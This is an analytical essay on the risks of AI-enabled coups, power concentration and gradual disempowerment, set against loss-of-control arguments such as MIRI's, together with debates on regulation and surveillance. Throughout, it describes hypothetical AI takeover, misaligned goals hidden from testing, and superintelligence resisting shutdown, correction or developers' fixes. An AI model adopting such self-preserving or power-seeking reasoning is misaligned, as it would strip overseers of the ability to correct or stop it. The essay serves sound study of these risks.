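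An AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup would rely on the same capabilities, including the ability to hack military systems or run an economy without human workers. In a takeover, the AI seizes power for itself, while in a coup, people use AI to seize power. Aligning AI with its developer's or user's intentions rules out a takeover by the AI, but it gives people plotting a coup a more dependable tool. If alignment fails, a coup remains possible, but Forethought expects that the AI might later remove the plotters and rule in their place.

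### Safeguards against a coup

Many of the proposed safeguards work against both dangers. Auditing a model for hidden loyalties also means searching for hidden goals that arose in other ways. Security that stops insiders from tampering with training protects the model regardless of their motives, provided it also stops the chief executive. Forethought recommends that developers publish rules requiring their AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, let several independent groups test whether it complies, and share their most capable systems with a range of outside parties so that no small group has exclusive access.

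Under this plan, governments would write those duties into law and contracts. They would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person could command enough of it to stage a coup. Oversight staff would work for the legislature as well as the executive. Governments would also avoid merging frontier development into one national project unless other risks made it necessary.

Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An independent body would check that they complied. Cotra also considers keeping several companies at the same level, but notes that a tighter race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe. One reader thought governments were more likely to nationalise the companies, partly or fully, in which case the executive could decide what AI is aligned to.

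Making AI obey the law would do much less to stop a president who has the votes to change the law than to stop a general attempting a coup, and democratic backsliding usually happens through elected leaders. In Forethought's third scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with loyal AI, and judges allow it under pressure. An AI that followed the law would go along with this at each stage. To resist, it would have to judge whether a lawful order undermined the constitution, and many people would not want AI to make that judgment.

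The authors accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They reply that some safeguards, such as limits built into the technology, are hard for one person to undo, and that leaders may never want to seize power if they never see an opportunity. The second reply is plausible for people who would end up in a coup without having planned one, as in the scenario with the robots, but it hardly applies to somebody who already wants power.

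### How likely it is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves alignment, so that AI obeys whoever controls it.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and the elected leader of a democracy who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%. A company would have to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. (This disagrees with Cotra's scenario mainly about speed. A government can stop only what it notices in time.)

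These figures are largely one person's judgment. The author describes them as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. Breaking a question into parts can expose mistakes, but the resulting estimates still rest on guesses.

The two assumptions also shrink the figure. Somebody who wants the chance that superintelligence arrives, alignment succeeds and fewer than 25 people then take control has to multiply:

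*chance of superintelligence × chance that alignment is solved, given superintelligence × 23%*

The first two columns below are invented.

| Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, given superintelligence | Fewer than 25 people in control |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 16.6% |
| 80% | 50% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 20% | 2.3% |

In the second row, the routes through company leaders alone come to 3.2%. Even the figure in the bottom row is high for an event of this kind, so the argument still holds when the conditions are included. The products also omit possible cases in which a small group seizes a country using AI well short of superintelligence, or using misaligned AI that hasn't yet turned against the group.

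The multiplication also implies that success at alignment, the main task of AI safety, would make extreme power concentration more likely. In the second row, raising the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 75% raises the chance of extreme power concentration from 9.2% to 13.8%, because superintelligence would obey somebody in more of the futures where it arrives. This is no reason to neglect alignment, since the same improvement lowers by 20 percentage points the chance that superintelligence arrives and nobody can rely on it.

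Independent courts and a watchful legislature could stop an elected leader who teams up with a company, but they would do very little about a foreign autocracy that wins the race to superintelligence. So only part of the 23% is a reason to protect democratic institutions at home.

### Losing power without a plotter

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a coup, even if nobody wanted to take it. The paper applies the word "alignment" to societies as well as machines. An economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think ours are fairly well aligned, both because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. They believe we underrate this dependence because we have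 never seen a society without it.

The economy is their clearest case. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. People mostly produce things for other people, so the economy produces coffee and houses without anyone having to direct it toward human needs. If AI does the work, wages stop being the main way people get money, and their spending no longer determines what the economy makes. Each firm has a reason to move in this direction because firms that keep people in charge of every decision will lose to those that don't.

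The argument about the state draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more responsive because they needed taxes, labour and soldiers. Governments that wanted educated workers and willing recruits paid for schools and extended political rights. South Korea and Taiwan made such investments under autocratic rule, and two generations later they were democracies. The oil states in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' draft illustrate the reverse.

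Culture is the third system. Harmful ideas have always needed human believers, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems able to create and spread ideas among themselves would remove that limit.

People may struggle to use one system to repair another, for example by taxing AI companies to support household incomes, because by then the companies would have more money to spend on lobbying and persuasion, and citizens would have less to bargain with. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably, perhaps on a basic income, but have less and less say in decisions. In the severe one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. "Gradual Disempowerment" says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

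Their weakest step is the inference from lost bargaining power to lost rights. Pensioners in rich democracies neither work nor fight, yet they keep the vote and governments court them, so institutions can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. But pensioners are a minority in societies that still run on human work, and their children and former colleagues have leverage. The example may not extend to a society in which nobody has leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, argues that accounts of this type also assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalled, or voters halted it, people would have more time to build new protections.

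Gradual disempowerment fits the direct-harm argument only loosely. Democracy loses its substance, but there may be no seizure of power, and power may end up with AI systems rather than with any person. A rule against coups would not prevent this, and researchers trained to look for malicious actors could miss the whole process.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People might also give up power because they thought AI would use it better. *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Decides?* (Parekh, 2026) uses "handoverism" for the view that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will let superintelligent AI make its decisions, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning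 life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. The company said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

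All of these people run competing companies, and what some employees believe is not company policy. The distinction between governing and completing a task is more interesting than their quarrel. It is clear at the extremes but hard to draw in the middle, where Kulveit and colleagues expect problems to arise. Deciding one application for disability benefit is a task. An AI system that decides every application, when no official has time to check its decisions, is setting a large part of a country's welfare policy. A government could move from the first to the second through a series of sensible purchases, without ever voting on whether AI should govern.

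The handover could also be democratic, with voters knowingly delegating some decisions, as they already do with central banks. The direct-harm argument applies to this delegation only if later voters couldn't reverse it, because it would then bind people who had no part in the choice.

### Whether superintelligence would end democracy by default

Dickens (2026), in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no one person can do too much damage, and that even well-aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) would end that balance. Suppose DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first ASI and the head of the programme decides to take power. The ASI would defeat the army if the president ordered it to seize the data centres, and DARPA could ignore any law Congress passed. Democracy would survive only if whoever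 controlled the system allowed it to. The argument applies whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence first.

Dickens sees two possible ways to avoid dictatorship. The first is for AI to progress slowly, with many people controlling it at every stage and no new generation strong enough to overpower all the copies of the last. But frontier systems need enormous computers, and distributing the systems widely makes misuse and misalignment more likely. The second is for the superintelligence itself to protect democracy and refuse orders to violate people's rights. It would then have to resist anyone who tried to change that part of it, including developers who had found a mistake. AI safety researchers generally want to be able to correct an AI after building it, so the second option would give up a protection against loss of control in order to prevent dictatorship.

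A reader commented on the essay that the more likely result is a messy contest in which more of democracy survives. Dozens of serious developers in rival countries are racing each other. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't use it to establish stable governments. Nuclear weapons also gave a few states extreme advantages, and the result was dangerous but not totalitarian. Inside any organisation that attempted a coup, some people would leak or sabotage the plan.

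Some of these points assume that rulers still need other people's cooperation, which the direct-harm argument denies. Armies failed in Afghanistan partly because governing required cooperative local police, officials and soldiers, and sabotage from within requires insiders. The reply is stronger on how superintelligence would work. If it resembled a large team of brilliant researchers in a data centre, it would still need electricity, land, spare parts and human staff from the country around it. For a time, at least, other people could switch it off. Overwhelming physical power would take longer to build, perhaps 5 to 15 years by the reader's guess, and governments could use that time.

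There is evidence that people under pressure use new technology too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) agrees that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but finds that it also helps activists organise and expose corruption. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that writers on lock-in and gradual disempowerment underestimate the institutions that have steered liberal societies away from similar predicted crises. Gunitsky gives an example from autocratic China, where a system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

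All of this history comes from states that needed people's cooperation. The Chinese bureaucrats won because their superiors couldn't do without them. The history is therefore good evidence about the next few years, when states will still need many people's cooperation, but weak evidence about a time when AI has made that cooperation unnecessary.

"Strong default" still overstates what the argument supports. Nonplus takes the danger very seriously and makes the same two assumptions as Dickens, yet arrives at 23% rather than near certainty. The two are not estimating quite the same thing, since a dictatorship run by a party of thousands would end democracy without putting fewer than 25 people in charge. But such a wide gap between people who share so many premises suggests that the premises don't settle the matter.

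### Whether the result would be a permanent catastrophe

A catastrophic concentration of power need not be permanent. Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, allies changed sides, or another country defeated them. Forethought suggests that AI might stop a dictatorship from ending in any of these ways. AI systems could go on pursuing a dead ruler's goals. A ruler could replace even the closest allies with loyal AI. And a coup in the country that leads in AI, currently the United States and possibly China in future, might allow the coup's leaders to dominate all other countries.

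All three conditions would have to hold. A dictator who had full control of a country that rents its AI could still be overthrown by a foreign power, or lose power because the supplier cut off access. A ruling group of 25 could also split into factions. So the case for permanence is much stronger for a coup in the United States or China than for one in Uganda, and much stronger with superintelligence than without it. If a coup's leaders held power for 40 years, that would be a disaster on the scale of the worst in the last century, but it is less clear that it would be comparable to the end of humanity's prospects.

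How bad the outcome would be also depends on what the rulers wanted. Having everything they needed could make them cruel or generous. Proponents of the direct-harm argument can answer that no one should have to rely on such luck, and that even kind rulers make mistakes, which nobody else could then correct. But the same reasoning counts against locking in today's institutions. Dickens observes that people value democracy because it beats the known alternatives, and that locking it in would rule out anything better.

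The LessWrong post suggests that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover. Others think it would be far less bad, and one reader showed why the difference matters with an example in which an AI takeover destroys 100 points of value and a human takeover destroys 10. If a successful coup ended the race to build AI, and with it the risk of AI takeover, it would replace that risk with a certain loss of 10 points. Anyone who put the chance of AI takeover above 10% should then welcome the coup.

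In the same discussion on *AI-enabled coups*, another participant pointed out a flaw in this argument. Plotters have to trust their AI just when it could most easily keep power for itself. If it hands power over, alignment has probably gone well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. To use invented numbers, suppose a takeover is a loss of 100 points and a coup is a loss of 10. Suppose also that the risk of takeover is 2% in the half of possible futures where alignment goes well and 38% in the other half. The average risk is 20%, which seems to favour the coup. But if human plotters keep power only in the first half, each successful coup replaces an expected loss of 2 points with a loss of 10. A third participant was less sure that a handover would prove much, because a misaligned AI might benefit from leaving a human in office for a while.

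The direct-harm argument still holds after this exchange, but because an AI takeover might be much worse than a coup, measures against coups have to be judged partly by how they affect the risk of takeover. Audits for hidden loyalties easily pass this test, but keeping several AI companies closely matched may not.

Fear of a coup can also cause one. A politician who believes that a rival will use AI to seize power has an excuse to do it first, or to put allies in charge of the AI companies, and will describe this as defending democracy. Safety rules that leave only a few people in control of the technology carry a similar danger. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that only one group can win such a contest, that allies often turn on each other, and that nearly everyone would do better to work together to stop anyone from winning. Another agreed but doubted that all leaders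 understand this, since the United States and the Soviet Union both kept installing dictators of doubtful loyalty abroad during the Cold War. Forethought similarly urges leaders who don't yet know who would win to cooperate.

That appeal works less well across borders, where the obvious defence against one of the two largest routes in the 23% estimate makes the other more likely. To stop an autocracy from overtaking the democracies in AI, a democratic government would work closely with its leading company, move fast and keep the results secret. Doing so would also give an elected leader and an AI company the means for a coup, even if the leader were sincere about the foreign danger. Some safeguards do apply to the person who proposes them. Buying military AI from several suppliers limits the president who signs the order as much as the next one, whereas appointing a trusted friend to supervise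 the laboratories limits only the president's opponents.

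## The argument for keeping AI safety to loss of control and mass harm

Someone can fear an AI-enabled coup and still want AI safety researchers to leave it to others. Holders of the narrow view think that a worse danger comes first, and that most plans for sharing power over superintelligence assume somebody will be able to control it. The fullest statement of their case is *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an introduction to extinction risk written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the co-authors.

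### Why MIRI expects extinction

The argument starts from the claim that AI will surpass human abilities. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human at it. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can often build a bigger artificial brain by connecting more chips.

MIRI next argues that very capable AI will pursue goals doggedly, because long and complicated tasks require it. The chess program Stockfish drops any plan that stops working but keeps playing to win. A superintelligence with the same disposition would treat people who tried to change its goals or switch it off as obstacles. It would do so even without an instinct for self-preservation, since it could hardly reach its goal once switched off.

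MIRI also thinks the goals will be the wrong ones. Developers train a model until it behaves well rather than writing goals into it, and a model can behave well for many reasons. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who like sweet and fatty food, including junk food that does them no good. Tests can't show whether a model has the right goals. Giving a candidate power in a board game while they know someone is watching wouldn't show whether they would abuse great power. The first real test comes when an AI is able to take over, and if it fails, people can't try again.

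A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, probably without malice, because people use land and energy that it could put to other purposes, and they might build a rival. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans. These scientists would do about two hundred years of thinking each week, although experiments would slow them down.

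MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Other researchers who take the danger seriously give lower or much vaguer figures. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who suggested 10% within 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% on another. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said somewhere between 10% and 90%.

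Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, judged the case unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Much of the dispute about democracy also depends on how hard alignment is.

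### Whether it matters who builds it

If MIRI is right, everyone dies whether a company, an army, a liberal democracy or a dictatorship builds the first superintelligence. MIRI argues that a superintelligence, unlike an ordinary weapon, would control the people who built it.

This argument about order is at least a decade old. In December 2015 the founders of OpenAI announced that they would share their AI widely, so that no single company or villain could dominate everyone else. An interviewer asked whether sharing it would help Dr. Evil. The blog essay *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) replied that if Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligence, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because people had no right to expect that anyone would have usable control of the first one.

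The essay also accused OpenAI of making the greater danger worse in order to reduce the lesser one. If a careful team publishes how to build a superintelligence and then spends years on testing, the most careless developer in the world can download the plans and run it that afternoon. This is the narrow view's best example of what can go wrong when people who worry about concentrated power set safety policy. The Future of Life Institute (2015), which works on extreme risks from technology, took a milder position that year. It considered oppressive governments' use of superintelligence worth studying, but "fairly separate" from the problem of control.

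Defenders of the order argument accept that it depends on how AI develops. Slate Star Codex conceded that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, people would have to worry about who controlled it, and OpenAI's plan would make sense. The essay warned of a jump from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond any human within about a month. So far, AI has improved over years, through many products that mostly do what their users want, including users in Iranian and Chinese intelligence. MIRI can answer that this period will end and that obedience now is poor evidence of obedience later. That may be true, but a coup could happen before this period ends.

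Who builds a superintelligence is a separate question from who decides whether anyone may build one. MIRI wants a worldwide ban, and it wants governments to prepare for one by creating an "off switch". This means tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settling in advance who can order a shutdown. MIRI warns that this will get harder as economies come to depend on AI. Because this work falls to governments, it matters a great deal who governs in the years before anyone builds a superintelligence. On this point, the narrow view includes a version of the dependence argument.

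It is a limited version, though. MIRI needs governments that believe the warning and keep their agreements, but whether democracies do this better is an empirical question. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years might also reasonably think that lobbying for a treaty is quicker than first repairing courts and elections.

A more hopeful form of the order argument is that researchers should solve alignment now and let aligned superintelligence help with politics afterwards. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are possible only before then. The point about agreements seems right, because a government that has already won the race has little reason to share power.

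The order argument also covers only half of the narrow view. A terrorist who designs a pathogen with AI is using a system that obeys, so it matters very much who has access. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, goes further and argues that the basic danger is the raw power that superintelligence gives people, whether or not it goes rogue. People who want AI safety to cover engineered pandemics but not coups therefore have to argue that pandemics are worse, since obedient AI could be used for either.

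### Whether a lost election can be undone

Voters who choose a bad government can remove it at the next election, but extinction is permanent. Slate Star Codex, discussing the possibility that Google might take over the world, admitted to preferring constitutional government but said that a Google takeover didn't weigh "on the same scale" as the probable destruction of the human race.

How well the comparison works depends on what happened to the election. If a deceptive robocall swings a close vote, the damage is real but usually lasts one term. A stolen election is harder to undo, but people sometimes reverse one where courts and an opposition survive. In 2004, Ukraine's supreme court annulled a rigged presidential vote and ordered another. The damage is worse still if those in office make sure that no later vote can remove them.

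As the previous section explained, AI could make that last case permanent, but only in a country that leads in AI and has no rival that could defeat it. 80,000 Hours points out that if machines do all the work and all the fighting, people can't resist a regime by withholding their labour or using force. It adds that rulers might make their own moral blind spots permanent, as if the Romans' views had been fixed as policy forever. A final election in such a country could therefore be about as irreversible as extinction.

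So the severity argument supports excluding from AI safety much of what people usually mean by protecting elections, such as countering fake videos and misleading calls, but it is a much weaker reason to exclude work on preventing AI-enabled seizures of power.

Two outcomes can be equally permanent without being equally bad. People living under a permanent dictatorship are at least alive. 80,000 Hours lists some reasons their lives might be tolerable: AI could make everyone rich if the rulers allowed it, and rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to censor or torture people. It doesn't find these reasons very convincing, since rulers could still be spiteful or fanatical, and it cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians in four years.

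Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) questions whether AI takeover would be the worse outcome. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers mostly reward AI for being kind and honest, and they can watch it far more closely than parents watch a child. An AI that took over would be one whose training had failed, but the training might have failed mainly to make it accept correction, and it might still care about things that people care about. A person who took over would probably be more ruthless than most, and people, unlike AI, are prone to revenge and sadism.

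*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* also gives reasons why an AI takeover could be worse. Developers may train future models mostly on automated tasks such as writing software, which reward getting things done rather than kindness. An AI with drives like that might fill the future with things of no value to anyone. The author still leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, but calls the note rough. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader recalled that people had considered the question before and concluded that a human takeover was probably better.

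MIRI and Forethought disagree about what training does. If it leaves an AI with goals that no human would recognise, an AI takeover means extinction, and very few human dictators would be as bad. If training mostly works, an AI takeover is less likely and less terrible. People's views on how bad an AI takeover or a human dictatorship would be are therefore tied to their views on how likely each one is.

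### Whether the projects need different names

In March 2024, Yudkowsky objected to how people were using the term "AI safety". He told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are projects that should have different names. "It is usually wiser to think about different problems differently," he said. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, similarly said that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

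The two projects in Yudkowsky's example call for different thinking. A bank can look for bias in records of past loans, correct its model and check again next year. MIRI argues that nobody will have records of past superintelligences to study or be able to correct a fatal mistake. If both projects are called AI safety, a government could truthfully report doubling its AI safety spending while spending nothing on preventing extinction. Albergotti noted that the new US AI Safety Institute had a remit that ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. He compared this to asking the regulator of workplace accidents to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

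Yudkowsky also said that most people in the field of AI bias had scorned extinction risk, and guessed that they were broadening every term for work on preventing extinction to kill that work. The article offers no evidence for this motive beyond the broadening itself.

Narrower names have not worked well. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, people invented "alignment" to name the hard technical problem of making an AI that others can safely delegate to, but later used it in several other ways, which caused important confusions. Yudkowsky and others tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", but few people adopted it.

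Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disputed the history, telling Albergotti that AI safety had always covered a broad range of harms and that the recent change was the British government's attempt to narrow it. In an earlier article in *Science*, she had named democracy among the values that safe AI must protect. But even if AI safety has always been broad, the term can still be confusing.

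A better reply is that a field can have a broad name and narrower names for its parts. Cardiology and oncology are both medicine, but a hospital can still report what it spends on each. This answers Yudkowsky as long as budgets and official reports use the narrower names, and in the cases he complained about, they often didn't.

His example is also an easy one, because fair lending has little in common with preventing extinction. The same is true of tracing a robocall. But the audits for hidden loyalties described in the previous section also check for a model's own hidden goals, and splitting that work between two fields would make it worse.

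### How the ranking depends on alignment

As the previous section showed, successful alignment makes a seizure of power more likely, because the AI then obeys somebody. *The alignment trap* argues that well-aligned AI would let powerful organisations act as truly unified bodies, "unconstrained by human organizational limits". So the more likely alignment is to succeed, the more weight seizure of power deserves compared with loss of control.

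Suppose that superintelligence arrives. Roughly:

*chance of catastrophe through loss of control = chance that alignment fails × chance of catastrophe if it fails*

*chance that a few people seize power = chance that alignment succeeds × chance of a seizure if it succeeds*

For the last of these terms, take the 23% from the LessWrong post discussed in the previous section. For the chance of catastrophe if alignment fails, take 80%, which is invented. Then compare a pessimist about alignment with an optimist:

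| Chance that alignment succeeds | Catastrophe through loss of control | Seizure of power by a few people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 8% | 20.7% |

For the pessimist, loss of control is about 31 times as likely as a seizure of power, while for the optimist a seizure is more than twice as likely as loss of control. The two are equally likely when alignment has about a 78% chance of success.

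That point depends on how bad each catastrophe would be. If a seizure of power is only a tenth as bad as loss of control, the two dangers are equal at about 97%, and even the optimist in the table should worry more about loss of control. If a seizure is 1.5 times as bad, as somebody persuaded by Forethought's note might think, they are equal at about 70%. The exact comparison matters little for the pessimist, because a seizure would have to be more than 30 times as bad as loss of control to be the greater danger.

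Published estimates differ as much as the two rows do. MIRI gives extinction more than 90%. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a LessWrong post, gives a stable autocracy more than 50% on the current path. It includes a simulation in which the time for preventing this runs out around 2027, though its author expects the simulation to be wrong in specific ways. The two figures can't both be right, because an autocracy that ends with AI killing everyone isn't stable. Someone who expects a lasting autocracy run with superintelligence must expect the AI to keep obeying, which MIRI thinks is very unlikely. People who hold these two views could agree completely about how bad dictatorship is and still rank the dangers in opposite orders.

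Under MIRI's position, it still makes sense to ask who should rule. In May 2026, an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking featuring MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, raised the question of who should be trusted to steer a superintelligence even if alignment were solved. But MIRI estimates that if governments fail to act, people have less than a one in ten chance of surviving to face that question.

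The table leaves out some dangers that would count against the narrow view. Like the 23% estimate, it omits coups that use weaker AI, and it also omits gradual disempowerment. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper on that subject, told 80,000 Hours that even AI aligned to particular people or groups might take civilisation towards outcomes that nobody wants. Counting this risk in the futures where alignment succeeds would lower the point at which political dangers outweigh loss of control.

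The table also treats the chance of a seizure as fixed, although it depends partly on what would-be plotters believe. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who fear an AI might turn on them will be less willing to use it to seize power. MIRI's warnings may therefore prevent some coups, if would-be plotters hear them. But if several groups think a rival is about to take over, they will probably take more risks with their own systems, such as by testing them for less time.

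## The argument that safety measures can themselves weaken democracy

MIRI's "off switch" would give governments sweeping powers over AI hardware and research. Some people who care about democracy find those powers about as frightening as superintelligence. Most of them accept that AI can do great harm, but they doubt that a small group with exceptional control over the technology would use that control only for safety, or ever give it up.

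Some people in AI safety share the worry. Forethought counts exclusive access to advanced AI among the main risk factors for a coup. Aguirre, who argues for limits on advanced AI in *Keep The Future Human*, calls power concentration "a real concern". The dispute is about which safety measures make power concentration worse, and by how much.

### Licences and restricted access

In 2023 a group of researchers, many with ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed that governments set standards for developing frontier models and enforce them, for instance through licences. The idea has returned in proposals before the US Congress. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, replied that this could create a dangerous imbalance of power. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model, or a pen, that is impossible to misuse, so a regulator who insists on safe models pushes developers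 to keep the full model to themselves and sell the public a narrow, filtered service. People inside the company can still retrain the full model, study its workings and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. An unelected licensing board decides who else gets this access, which could make the board the most powerful group in the world.

Howard also argues that restrictions will fail, because thieves can copy a model like any other file and volunteers can train one by linking their home computers. This is in tension with the first complaint, because the licensed companies won't keep their advantage for long if models leak that easily. Both can be true only if leaks mainly benefit criminals, spies and rich organisations while everyone else obeys the law and goes without the models.

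Howard would instead regulate how AI is used. People who do harm with AI would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this. Howard would leave development unregulated, arguing that a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That claim is weak, since developers run their models, often with access to tools and networks, well before they release them.

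Howard hopes that openly available models would make people safer, because most people would use them to create and protect. One objection is that wide access also helps attackers, and one attacker may do more damage than many well-meaning people can prevent. Wide access helps governments too. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that checking a frame from each of America's 100 million surveillance cameras every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year, and $300 million two years later if prices keep falling. If the leading companies refused to help, the government could download a slightly older model and use that instead. So dispersing AI may reduce the companies' power without protecting people from the state.

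### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop an alternative to restriction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly through society and people to stay in control of it. They worry most about dangers from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, such as mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero.

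Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their main objection is that these policies create single points of failure. If thousands of applications rely on one approved model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a country's defence consists of keeping AI scarce, one leak can defeat it. They prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. For example, a government worried about engineered pathogens could screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would also help against a terrorist who had never used AI.

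They also object on principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they think the case for some AI restrictions rests on such beliefs. But a company that builds superintelligence also acts on a controversial belief, that the system will be safe, and everyone else shares the risk if the company is wrong. So the principle doesn't determine whose freedom should be limited.

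A follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), describes three features that make an intervention harder to justify: it acts on predicted harm, it restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing law passed by a legislature has the first two, while an emergency order blocking a model has all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect such measures to escalate. Open-weight models are only months behind the best private ones, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous ability scarce for longer would have to restrict downloads, then paid online access, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They accept that a short delay can help defenders prepare. If AI is advancing fast, a few months could matter a great deal, because a hospital could use them to find and repair flaws before criminals had the same tools.

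The case for resilience therefore depends heavily on a forecast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a rebuttal, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, including open releases, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these proposals cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice suits a subsidy or a new regulator better than an open release, because nobody can recall a model that people all over the world have downloaded.

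### If defenders cannot keep up

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers what would happen if resilience failed. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from materials like glass, metal and batteries.

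Some people would use such a weapon even if they were certain to be caught. If they are one in a million, there are about 8,000 of them in the world, and each could destroy a city. Persuading half of them not to attack would help surprisingly little, because the number of attackers needed to ruin a civilisation might be anything from one to many thousands, and it probably doesn't fall between 4,000 and 8,000. Bostrom suggests that halving the group might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

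Governments would then need policing that could stop anyone from preparing an attack, and global institutions that could deal with states unwilling to do this. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. Watching the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of global income. Because the system would take years to build and there might be only days or hours of warning, a government might build it early and leave it on standby.

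Bostrom does not say that governments should do this, all things considered. He warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, that an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, and that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. The strength of his argument depends on how likely it is that a black ball exists, which nobody knows. The scheme also doesn't require democracy. Bostrom notes that a single superpower could, in theory, impose it on the rest of the world.

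Bostrom could still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on many practical measures, since he also wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. They disagree about whether to prepare for a technology that defenders can't answer before anyone has seen it. Installing a surveillance system but leaving it off until it is needed is a poor compromise, because the system could be abused as soon as it is in place but would help only if somebody invented such a technology.

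### Tracking chips

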